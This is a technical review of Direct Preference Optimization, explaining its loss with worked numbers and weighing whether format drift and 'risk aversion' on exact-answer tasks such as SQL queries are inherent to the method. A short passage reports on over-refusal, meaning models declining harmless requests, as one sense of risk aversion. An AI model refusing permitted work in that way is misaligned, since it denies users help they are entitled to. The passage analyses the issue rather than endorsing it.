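# Risk aversion and format instability in Direct Preference Optimization: the reported failures and how far they are inherent

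## How Direct Preference Optimization works and what the two complaints mean

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response in each pair as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to human judgments, then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs with a single loss function, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers adopted it within months. Lambert's *Lecture 6* lists Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 among the models trained with it in 2023, and Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 in 2025.

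Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on writing positive film reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and responding in single-turn dialogue, tasks where many different outputs are acceptable. People have since made two complaints about DPO on tasks that require one specific output or an exact format. The first, format instability, is that the trained model breaks the required structure or gets fewer answers right. The second, risk aversion, is a less precise complaint that the model has become too cautious.

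### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

DPO follows pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Pretraining on a large body of text teaches a model to continue a passage, and SFT then trains it to reproduce example responses. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that SFT teaches format and describes preference training as largely a matter of style. On that account, a model that follows a format correctly before DPO learned to do so during SFT, and the main question is whether DPO preserves or weakens that ability.

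The developer then freezes one copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, π_ref, and uses DPO to train another copy, π. Each training example contains a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for winner) and a rejected response y_l (l for loser). In the standard recipe, the reference model generates both responses. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, and the model that wrote those responses may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred responses to narrow the gap between the data and the reference model.

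The derivation starts from an assumption about how judgments arise. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives every response a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y). The chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

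RLHF looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The second term therefore penalizes moving away from the reference, and β sets how strongly.

This problem has an exact solution. Lambert's lecture reaches it by rearranging the objective into a single KL divergence between π and a reweighted copy of the reference. Such a divergence falls to zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best model is the reweighted copy:

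π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. An extra unit of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to other responses when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, but Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so calculating it would take far too much computation.

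Rafailov and colleagues got round Z(x) by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes their difference. Only probabilities from the two language models remain. The last step puts the model in training in the place of the optimal one and makes the recorded judgments as likely as possible. That gives the DPO loss for a pair:

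loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Each term inside the outer bracket is the implicit reward of a response, which is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

Each training step follows the gradient of the loss, which pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes have the same strength, β × σ(−margin). The factor σ(−margin) is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and close to 0 once the margin is wide, so training concentrates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

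The larger β is, the closer the model stays to the reference. To reach a margin of 2, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by 2 when β is 1 and by 20 when β is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during optimisation. β therefore controls the model less tightly than the formula suggests, and a run that stops early or takes large steps can end up somewhere that β alone does not predict.

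### One pair in numbers

Suppose a user asks how many customers placed an order. The preferred response is a database query that counts distinct customers. The rejected response counts orders, so it counts some customers twice. The reference model gives the preferred query a log-probability of −4 (1.8%) and the rejected query −2 (13.5%), and β is 0.1.

| State of the model | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss |
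|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the reference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A little training | −4 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| More training, one outcome | −3 | −7 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| More training, another outcome | −6 | −10 | 0.6 | 0.437 |

Training starts with the model equal to its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the initial loss is always −ln σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693. The loss starts there in this example too, even though the reference assigns a much higher probability to the wrong query.

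After a little training, the loss has dropped to 0.644, but the wrong query is still 2.7 times as likely as the right one. The loss measures only improvement over the reference, so it doesn't show which response is now more likely.

The last two rows have the same loss but describe very different models. In one, the probability of the right query has risen from 1.8% to 5.0%. In the other, it has fallen to 0.25%, a drop that researchers call likelihood displacement. The losses are equal because the loss depends only on the margin, and in the second model the wrong query's probability fell even further. When both queries become less likely, the loss also doesn't constrain which other responses become more likely.

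### Exact outputs and format drift

In a near-deterministic task, only one output, or a very small set of outputs, is acceptable. Writing database queries in SQL is a standard example. *KwaiSQL* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a query as correct when it returns the same result as a reference query. Several wordings can pass, but a query that counts rows when it should count distinct customers fails. Single-letter answers are stricter still, because the model must reply A or B and anything else is an error. With reasoning models, the constraint can be on format alone. The model writes its working between an opening and a closing tag, and software reads the answer from the text after the closing tag. If the closing tag is missing, the software finds no answer, even when the working is good.

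Such tasks make preference pairs easy to produce. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled several queries per question from the fine-tuned model and ran each one against the database to sort them into correct and incorrect, without any human judgment of quality.

They also make small errors more serious, because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and each token is a chance to go wrong. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a query has 60 tokens, with only one acceptable token at each position. A model that gives the right token 99.9% of the time at each position writes the whole query correctly 94% of the time. If that 99.9% drops to 99%, it succeeds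 only 55% of the time. The same drop would go unnoticed in a chat reply, because a different word usually leads to an equally good sentence.

The arithmetic applies to random sampling. Many evaluations instead have the model choose the most likely token at every step, in which case a drop in that token's probability from 99.9% to 99% changes nothing. Training damages the format only where it reverses the order of two tokens that were almost equally likely. A small shift can therefore be harmless or seriously damaging for the same model, depending on the decoding method, and a report that DPO broke a format is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

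Format drift is a change in the form of outputs that breaks a required structure, for example by adding text around the answer, omitting a tag, repeating text, or failing to stop. It differs from an ordinary wrong answer, but scoring both as zero on a benchmark hides the difference. It also occurs in models trained without DPO. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that versions of Google's Gemma models trained by SFT, or by another baseline called tie-training, answered one set of multiple-choice questions with a long calculation and hit the length limit before naming an option, so few of their answers could be scored. The same results include no such warning for the DPO-trained version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma.

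DPO also does not fail on every exact output. Zhao and colleagues applied it to single letters. Each prompt showed two candidate queries, labelled A and B, with summaries of their results, and the preferred response was the letter of the better query. This task suits DPO because the two letters share nearly all the probability. Any probability the rejected letter loses must go to the preferred one, so the bad outcome in the table's last row can hardly occur. The same is not true of a long query. After this training, the model also wrote better queries. The share of questions for which at least one of sixteen attempts was right rose from 81.79% to 82.83%. The gain is small and comes from one benchmark, but it rules out the crudest version of the complaint.

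### What "risk aversion" can mean

In everyday use, "risk aversion" describes a model that refuses or hedges too much. The false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, measures over-refusal directly. Hedging is harder to count, and on tasks that require an exact answer it overlaps with format drift, because a correct number surrounded by three sentences of qualification may fail the same check as a wrong one.

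People also call a model risk-averse when it stays too close to familiar outputs. The likely cause is β, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a setting for "policy conservativeness" ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). If SFT taught the format, a higher β should help preserve it, but the model would learn less from the pairs. Correcting both format drift and excessive closeness to the reference would therefore require opposite changes to β.

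In decision theory, risk aversion has a narrower meaning, which concerns how a training objective values uncertain reward. A risk-neutral objective maximises average reward and, according to *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), does not depend on any other feature of the reward distribution. A risk-averse objective gives up some average reward to avoid rare disasters. *TAP* (2026), which trains agents to carry out real-world tasks safely, gives the example of an agent that can either act at once or check first. Checking slightly lowers the reward of most attempts but occasionally prevents serious harm, so acting at once can have the higher average reward even though a risk-averse objective ranks checking higher.

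de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, work out where DPO stands on this scale. They use the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed reward that an objective values as highly as a given gamble, and define the risk offset as the certainty equivalent minus the average. A negative offset is risk aversion in the textbook sense. For a response whose reward has average m and spread s, compared with a pool of responses with average m₀ and spread s₀, and with bell-shaped distributions throughout, the offset for DPO is

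(m − m₀) × ( s₀ / √(s₀² + s²) − 1 )

They call DPO "boundedly risk-seeking" on this basis, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, comes out risk-neutral. The label fits only responses whose average reward is below m₀. If m₀ is 0 and both spreads are 1, a response with an average reward of −1 gets an offset of +0.29, which is risk-seeking, but a response with an average of +1 gets −0.29, which is risk-averse. In effect, noise pulls every response's value towards the middle of the pool, because a comparison records which response won but not by how much.

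Their experiment fits that reading. In a simple game, a learner chose between an option that paid 10 on average and a decoy whose very noisy payoffs averaged zero. As the noise grew, DPO drifted from the good option towards choosing at random, which is not caution in any ordinary sense. It did so sooner than the method de Vries and colleagues propose. GRPO kept choosing the good option, provided its learning rate was lowered as the noise increased.

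On near-deterministic tasks, a checker that runs a query or compares a letter with the answer key returns the same result every time, so the spread s and the offset are both zero. The formal attitude to risk in this analysis therefore cannot be what makes a DPO-trained model refuse harmless requests or spoil a query on such tasks.

### When a failure counts as inherent

A failure can reasonably be called inherent to DPO if minimising the DPO loss produces it for every sensible choice of preference pairs, β, learning rate and starting model. If changing one of those while keeping the same loss removes the failure, it comes from the data, the settings or the earlier training. The most informative experiments keep the pairs and the starting model fixed and change only the loss. If a report shows only that a model got worse after DPO, readers cannot tell whether the loss or the pairs caused it,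 because both were introduced at the same time.

Some cases fall in between, where the loss allows a failure but something else causes it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses one. It proves that the loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability, as in the second row of the table, and that training can stall there because the gradient weakens as the margin grows. The paper's condition for this failure is that the reference favours the rejected response by at least the true reward difference divided by β. In the worked pair the reference favours the wrong query by 2, so with β at 0.1 the condition holds only if the true reward difference is 0.2 or less, which means that judges pick the right query at most 55% of the time. If they pick it 99% of the time, the reference would have to favour the wrong query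 by about 46, making it roughly 10^20 times as likely as the right one. The paper also accepts that under this condition the ideal RLHF solution ranks the pair wrongly too. So this failure is due in large part to a poor reference model, and it looks least likely on tasks with a clear right answer.

Pairs with a clear right answer cause a different problem, and this one does come from the loss. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the best margin for a pair as log(η/(1 − η)), where η is the probability that the preferred response wins. This margin grows without limit as η approaches 1.

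Published diagnoses do not always separate problems caused by the loss from problems caused by the data. *3D-Properties* (2024) traces DPO's instability to the interaction between the gradients of the two responses, but also studies how the distribution of the preference data changes the outcome. Raheja and Pochhi attribute likelihood displacement to the limits of offline data in their introduction and to an asymmetry in DPO's gradient in a later table. New preference pairs might fix a problem with the data, but fixing the asymmetry would require a different loss.

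## What surveys and practical guides say about DPO's weak spots

Three surveys deal mainly with DPO and its relatives. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups the literature by research question. Liu and colleagues group it by the part of DPO that each paper changes, and Raheja and Pochhi try to explain what causes each failure. Only Liu and colleagues ran their own tests, and nearly everything else in the three surveys comes from other people's experiments.

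### The failures they list

All three surveys cite the same paper, by Azar and colleagues (2023), for the claim that DPO overfits. That paper introduced an alternative loss called IPO, which sets a target for the margin and penalises the model for overshooting it, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Raheja and Pochhi limit the claim to deterministic preferences, where the same response always wins. Near-deterministic tasks produce such preferences, so this failure is directly relevant to them.

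Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, say that wrong labels can also make DPO overfit. A separate reward model usually gives scores within a limited range, while they say DPO's implicit reward for a wrongly preferred response can grow to infinity. In fact, the implicit reward of a rejected response can fall without limit, but that of a preferred response cannot rise without limit, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the reference model gives a response a log-probability of −4 and β is 0.1, the implicit reward of that response cannot exceed 0.4.

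All three surveys also describe the falling probability of preferred responses, which they call "likelihood collapse" or "likelihood displacement". Xiao and colleagues credit the observation to Pal and colleagues (2024), among others. The other two surveys rely on a gradient analysis by Feng and colleagues (2024) to explain it.

The surveys share Park and colleagues (2024) as a source on length growth but disagree about its cause. Raheja and Pochhi attribute it to the labels, because people and reward models prefer longer answers even when quality is equal. Xiao and colleagues also cite work linking length to implicit reward in the DPO objective itself. Srivastava and Aggarwal suggest that longer responses have lower perplexity under the reference model, which shrinks the denominator of the implicit reward. This is backwards, because lower perplexity means the reference model assigns a higher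 probability per token, which by itself makes the denominator larger.

Two findings suggest that DPO's weaknesses come more from the preference pairs than from the loss. Liu and colleagues cite Thakkar and colleagues, who found that DPO damaged general abilities far more than SFT did when the training data mixed different kinds of preference. Raheja and Pochhi cite Ivison and colleagues (2024), who gained 8% from better preference data and only 2.5% from replacing DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

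DPO has two different kinds of problem outside its training distribution, and one is in ranking responses. Both Liu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who used DPO's implicit reward to pick the better of two responses in five unfamiliar settings. Its accuracy fell by a modest 3% on average and by 7% at worst. The test did not directly measure what the model writes.

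The other weak spot concerns generation, where DPO can raise the probability of responses that nobody judged. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers and preference data that compare only two of them. A model that gives the preferred answer probability α, the rejected answer zero and the third answer 1 − α minimises the DPO loss whatever the size of α. A model that gives the preferred answer 1% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that gives it 99% of the time. The optimal RLHF solution would tie the third answer's probability to its probability under the reference model, but the last step of the DPO derivation drops this constraint.

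The overview concludes that developers should not use DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. Taken literally, that would rule out DPO for almost every task that requires a long, exact output, since a preference pair of database queries leaves nearly every other string unjudged. But the overview's example lets each answer's probability move freely and drives one of them to zero. Training a real model stops well short of that, and the model's parameters link the probabilities of similar answers. The example therefore shows what the loss permits but doesn't establish what training will do.

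### Where the two complaints fit

None of these lists of DPO failures includes "risk aversion" or "format instability", but some of the listed failures are close to format instability. Length growth could put extra text around an answer, and if the right output's probability falls, a malformed output could become more likely than the right one. The closest is the "alignment tax", the surveys' term for the loss of abilities during preference training. Under that heading, Liu and colleagues cite Pentyala and colleagues, who found that DPO can conflict with patterns the model learned in SFT. Format drift would be a natural example, since a model learns its format during SFT. But the surveys do not make that connection, and they report no rates of missing tags or unreadable answers.

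The claim that DPO makes models too cautious has weaker support. Srivastava and Aggarwal discuss refusals of harmless requests, but they attribute them to badly calibrated safety training and to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques its own outputs against written principles. Their account of DPO does not mention refusals. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that DPO makes models overconfident, which is closer to the opposite of hedging. However, a model can be overconfident and still refuse too often, so this evidence does not settle whether DPO causes excessive caution.

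The surveys give evidence both for and against risk aversion in DPO, if the term means staying too close to familiar outputs. Liu and colleagues report that DPO's KL constraint reduces the variety of outputs, but they also cite a finding that DPO overly favours content absent from its training data. Both they and Xiao and colleagues describe variants that add "pessimism", a deliberate penalty on responses that the data do not cover. The researchers who add this penalty evidently think DPO gives too much weight to unfamiliar responses.

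### One survey's own comparison

Liu and colleagues compared DPO with eight other preference methods, using four starting models. Two were base models, which they fine-tuned on a chat dataset and then trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of ranked responses. The other two, the Instruct models, were already instruction-tuned. For those, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but collected new responses from the models themselves, so the pairs were much closer to on-policy.

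Two of their six benchmarks test exact tasks. IFEval contains about 500 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as a word limit or a required format. MATH contains competition problems with definite answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Starting model | IFEval: SFT → DPO | IFEval: other eight methods | MATH: SFT → DPO | MATH: other eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
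| Mistral-7B-Base | 3.4 → 11.1 | 8.0 to 28.4 | 9.2 → 7.1 | 1.7 to 13.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 29.0 → 34.3 | 31.0 to 41.7 | 15.3 → 17.2 | 13.9 to 18.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.4 → 49.0 | 37.6 to 46.8 | 10.9 → 11.0 | 9.9 to 11.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.7 → 48.9 | 41.6 to 51.3 | 26.9 → 25.8 | 25.0 to 27.2 |

After DPO, IFEval scores rose for three of the four models. The fourth fell by 1.8 points, or about nine prompts. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO was the only one of the nine methods that did not lower the score. These results give little support to the idea that DPO is especially prone to breaking formats.

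The MATH results are mixed. The clearest loss is on Mistral-7B-Base, where the score fell from 9.2 to 7.1. On the same model, ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one stage, scored 13.5 on MATH and had the highest IFEval score, 28.4. These results don't establish that adding an SFT-style term protects exact answers. RRHF also has such a term but scored 1.7 on the same MATH test, the lowest of all the methods, and ORPO fell well below DPO on IFEval on both Instruct models. The methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of one component.

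The written summary is also less reliable than the numbers. Liu and colleagues write that ORPO had the highest average on both base models, but its average of 34.5 on Llama-3-8B-Base ranked fourth, behind SLiC-HF at 35.1.

A larger limitation is the training data. UltraFeedback consists of general chat responses ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so the experiment measures the side effects of chat preference training on exact tasks. It does not test DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, which is what most of the complaints are about.

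### The claim that failures come from combinations

Raheja and Pochhi argue that each failure they list arises from a specific, predictable combination of design choices, though only the first of the three examples in their introduction involves a combination. They attribute length growth to a biased reward model together with weak regularisation (weak limits on how far the model can move from its reference). They attribute mode collapse, in which a model produces nearly the same output again and again, to an overly strong KL penalty, and likelihood displacement to the limits of offline data.

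Their later summary table lists a single cause for each failure. For mode collapse, the cause listed is weak regularisation and the remedy is a stronger KL penalty, which means raising β. This contradicts the introduction, where the diagnosis implies lowering β.

The table attributes likelihood displacement to a gradient asymmetry, but the inequality it gives is wrong as printed. The slope of the loss with respect to log-probability is the same size for both responses, not larger for the rejected one. The inequality does hold for the probabilities themselves, because the slope with respect to a probability is that shared size divided by the probability. With the preferred query at 5.0% and the rejected one at 0.09%, the slope is about 55 times steeper for the rejected query. But training adjusts the model's parameters, not individual probabilities, so the steeper slope does not by itself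 explain why the preferred response would become less likely.

Of the weak spots in the survey, the combination of offline training and narrow data has the strongest support. The support comes from a theorem by Song and colleagues (2024) about coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses a model might produce. Offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best model only if the data cover the responses of every possible model. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best model's responses, because it generates new responses during training. This is a reason to prefer online methods when data are narrow, though DPO may still do well on a particular task without the guarantee.

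Testing the general claim would require varying two suspected causes together and checking whether the failure appears only when both are present. Raheja and Pochhi report no experiments, but they tabulate results for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where DPO scores 73.2% against 72.1% for SFT and 74.3% for PPO. The papers the table cites for PPO and DPO date from 2022 and 2023, before Llama 3 was released, so the figures must come from another source. They are weak evidence that DPO helps with exact answers.

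### What fine-tuning guides recommend

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends DPO for matters of subjective preference, such as tone and politeness, where several outputs are usually valid. The guide recommends SFT for "generating content in a specific format" and reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks with measurable feedback. OpenAI's DPO documentation names two best uses, summarising text with the right focus and writing chat messages in the right tone. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which no longer accepts new users.

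OpenAI's guide does not warn against using DPO for exact tasks. It lists two poor uses for DPO, learning completely new tasks and tasks without clear human preference signals, and it includes code generation quality and style among the good uses. The guide's only experiment trains a customer-service model on friendly and blunt replies, then uses another model to score its friendliness from 0 to 4. The average score rose by 0.45 from about 2.5. The experiment does not test whether DPO preserves a format.

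Companies differ on which tasks suit DPO. AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends the method for subjective outputs, tone and style, much as OpenAI does. Microsoft (2026) lists "Response Quality & Accuracy Improvement" first among DPO's best uses, and its sample pair marks Paris as the preferred answer for the capital of France and London as the rejected one. That pair only illustrates the data format, so it isn't evidence that DPO teaches facts well.

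Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning* recommends DPO for polishing a model that already works and for reducing specific failures by using them as the rejected responses. The company also supports preference pairs for tool calls, which must follow a strict structure. It advises against DPO for "single-target" data, meaning data with only one example response per prompt. A question with a single right answer can still have a preferred and a rejected response.

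The guides also disagree about β, the setting most likely to matter for preserving a format. OpenAI calls a value around 1 moderate and a sensible starting point, although its demonstration uses 0.1. Together AI treats 0.1 as low and aggressive, while AWS allows nothing above 0.5 and describes 0.1 as the higher, more cautious choice. Developers who report using a "conservative" β could therefore mean quite different values.

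None of the guides gives a failure rate for exact tasks, and the surveys can't supply one because they cover only what researchers chose to publish. Researchers who propose a new loss have a reason to publish cases where DPO does badly, while someone whose model kept its format through DPO has much less reason to write a paper about it. Agreement between surveys also adds little when they all cite the same study, as they do for overfitting. The surveys show that people have seen these failures, but not how often they occur or why.

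## What the mathematics predicts when only one answer is right

The surveys link DPO's overfitting to preferences that always go the same way, as they do on tasks with checkable answers. The derivation of the DPO loss assumes that each response has some chance of being preferred, so its formulas behave differently when one response is always preferred.

### When the preferred response always wins

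Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6 and 99.99% to 9.2, but no finite difference gives 100%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because the optimal model weights responses by e^(r/β), an infinite reward gap leaves the rejected response with a probability of zero. Raising β doesn't change this, because infinity divided by any β is still infinity, so at the optimum the KL penalty no longer holds the model near its reference.

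Preferences can also look certain when they aren't. If 80% of people would prefer one response, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and the data will then show a preference of 100%. With only one judgment per pair, as in some public datasets, every pair looks certain. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that with such data the model that minimises the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β.

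So the problem also affects chat data. But collecting more judgments of a chat reply would reveal the 20% who disagree and make the optimal reward gap finite, whereas rerunning a database query would leave the gap infinite.

Other training objectives set a finite target for the log-ratio gap, which is how much training widens the difference between the two log-probabilities. This gap equals the margin divided by β. The table compares the targets.

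| Objective, for a pair with a certain winner | Target log-ratio gap | Increase in the odds of right against wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 5 | 148 times |
| RLHF with reward 1 for right and 0 for wrong, β = 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 times |
| DPO with 10% label smoothing, β = 0.1 | 22 | 3.5 billion times |
| DPO | none | unlimited |

IPO minimises the squared distance between the gap and 1/(2τ), where τ is its counterpart of β. Label smoothing adjusts the DPO loss for an assumed chance that each label is wrong. The best margin is still the log-odds of the preference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) also proves this result. An assumed error rate of 10% therefore gives a target margin of ln 9, about 2.2, and dividing by a β of 0.1 gives a gap of about 22.

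Label smoothing makes the limit on the odds finite, but at a β of 0.1 that limit is so high that it hardly restrains the model. At a β of 1, the same smoothing would let the odds rise only ninefold.

A lower target isn't always better, either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which always wins. DPO's optimum gives the winner 100% probability at every setting. IPO's optimum gives it 99.3% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10. They count this as an advantage because τ still controls how far the model moves. But if the losing answer is wrong, IPO with τ = 1 still produces it 38% of the time.

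They also trained a very small model to choose among three options, using three comparisons that ranked the options consistently. After 18,000 steps, DPO chose the top option every time, at every τ they tried, while IPO still gave the other options some probability when τ was large. They present DPO's behaviour as overfitting, but it would be a success on a task where the top option is the only right answer.

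### Why giving a wrong answer zero probability could do harm

Zero probability for a wrong answer does no harm by itself, as the single-letter task showed, so any damage must come from something else.

Bad labels are one reason DPO can rule out correct answers. Suppose an exact-match checker rejects "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5". DPO's optimum gives "1/2" zero probability, just as it would for a real mistake, and raising β doesn't soften the effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also worry that when there are many possible outputs and little data, a response may appear in only one comparison and lose it, and DPO will push its probability to zero on that evidence alone. One loss is enough evidence against a query that returns the wrong result, but not against a correct query that lost to a tidier one.

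In principle, RLHF can also lead to infinite rewards, since its reward model fits the same kind of comparisons. In practice, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, reward models underfit such data and give finite scores, so the KL penalty keeps working. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

For long, exact outputs, the larger concern is that when training lowers the probability of the wrong answer, the DPO loss doesn't require the freed probability to go to the right one.

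### The loss sets a difference, not the probabilities

The table compares two possible results of training for a prompt with one right answer (the preferred response) and one common wrong answer (the rejected response). It groups everything else the model might write as "other outputs".

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Other outputs | Log-ratio gap | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
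| Reference | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.57 | 0.618 |
| Model B | 8% | 1% | 91% | 1.57 | 0.618 |

In both trained models, the right answer is eight times as likely as the wrong one, up from 1.67 times in the reference model. Both therefore have the same log-ratio gap, ln 8 − ln 1.67, or about 1.57, and the same loss at any β. Yet in Model B the probability of the right answer has fallen to 8%. The wrong answer has 1%, and the remaining 91% could be malformed answers, refusals or other correct wordings.

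RLHF would distinguish between the two models. Model B's KL divergence from the reference is 1.20, compared with 0.20 for Model A. RLHF would produce Model B only if its reward model scored the other outputs about 3.35β higher than the right answer. If the reward model scored them as low as the wrong answer, RLHF would give the right answer a probability of 83%.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a general version. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that every response has its own parameter, so the model can adjust each probability separately. Under those assumptions, a model minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response any probability above zero. Such a model can put nearly all its probability on outputs that appear nowhere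 in the data. They add that β can slow the approach to such a solution but "cannot alter the final destination".

Fisch and colleagues defend these assumptions by noting that language models have billions of parameters and that most prompts have only one or a few labels. This makes it plausible that a model could fit each pair separately, but not that training would produce such a fit.

IPO is underspecified in the same way. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between two probabilities without keeping either one close to its reference value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, give an example with three options, only two of which ever appear in comparisons, where infinitely many models minimise the IPO loss. The solution becomes unique if the comparisons can include every output the reference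 model can produce.

No dataset of long queries can meet that condition, but even one extra pair can help. Suppose the "other outputs" are a single malformed answer, and a second pair marks the right answer as preferred over it. On this new pair, the loss is 0.637 for Model A and 0.875 for Model B, so the same DPO loss now clearly favours Model A. The loss allows the failure, but the choice of pairs affects whether the failure shows up in the loss.

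Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, offer a reason to expect something like Model B. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a different problem, in which the KL penalty covers only responses in the dataset. In that problem, if a response in the dataset has a reward no higher than the best reward available outside it, the optimal solution cuts the response's probability to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference value. The right answer in the table would then fall from 50% to 18% or less. They suggest this explains why both probabilities often fall during DPO training.

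The argument is weaker for exact tasks. If only one output is correct, its reward is higher than that of any output outside the dataset, so the result doesn't apply to it. If several wordings of a query are equally correct, the result applies, but the optimal solution moves the freed probability to the outputs with the highest reward outside the dataset. If the reward is accurate, those are other correct queries, so accuracy doesn't fall.

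Two different starting problems lead to the same DPO loss, so we can't tell from the loss which problem's solution training will reach.

A low DPO loss does provide a narrower guarantee, about contextual preference accuracy. Wills and colleagues define this as how often training has made the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. They prove that accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss), where excess loss is the loss above the lowest achievable. An excess of 0.005 keeps accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best. But Models A and B both get perfect scores on this measure, and Wills and colleagues accept that it doesn't establish better outputs.

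The paper's main result concerns preferences that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent, which can happen even when the ranking is consistent. Suppose a judge ranks a correct answer in the right format first, a correct answer in the wrong format second and a wrong answer third, and chooses the better of any two 99% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores that fit the two comparisons between adjacent ranks would make the best answer beat the worst 99.99% of the time, not 99%. If all three comparisons are equally common, the scores with the lowest loss give 98.0% for adjacent ranks and 99.96% for the best against the worst. This error is small compared with the difference between Models A and B. The paper's bounds on this type of error also assume that no preference is certain, so they don't cover a task with a perfectly reliable checker.

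### Tokens that both responses share

Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, any opening that the two responses share drops out of the loss exactly. Consider a preferred query and a rejected one that differ by a single word:

- Preferred: `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders`
- Rejected: `SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM orders`

Both responses begin with `SELECT COUNT(`. The prompt and preceding text are the same for each of those tokens, so the model assigns them the same log-probabilities in both responses, as does the reference model. These cancel when the DPO loss subtracts one response's log-probability from the other's, so the loss contains no term for how likely the model is to begin the query correctly.

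Suppose the right and wrong answers begin with the same opening tag, and no other output does. Model A writes the tag 90% of the time. If that falls to 9% and nothing after the tag changes, Model A becomes Model B and the loss stays the same. DPO doesn't directly lower the tag's probability, but updates to other tokens can shift it because all tokens share the network's parameters, and such a shift won't raise the loss.

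Once the responses diverge, identical tokens no longer cancel. Both queries contain `customer_id) FROM orders`, but only one has `DISTINCT` before it, so the model gives the same tokens different probabilities in each query. DPO raises the probability of these tokens after the preferred opening and lowers it after the rejected one, even though nothing is wrong with them in either place.

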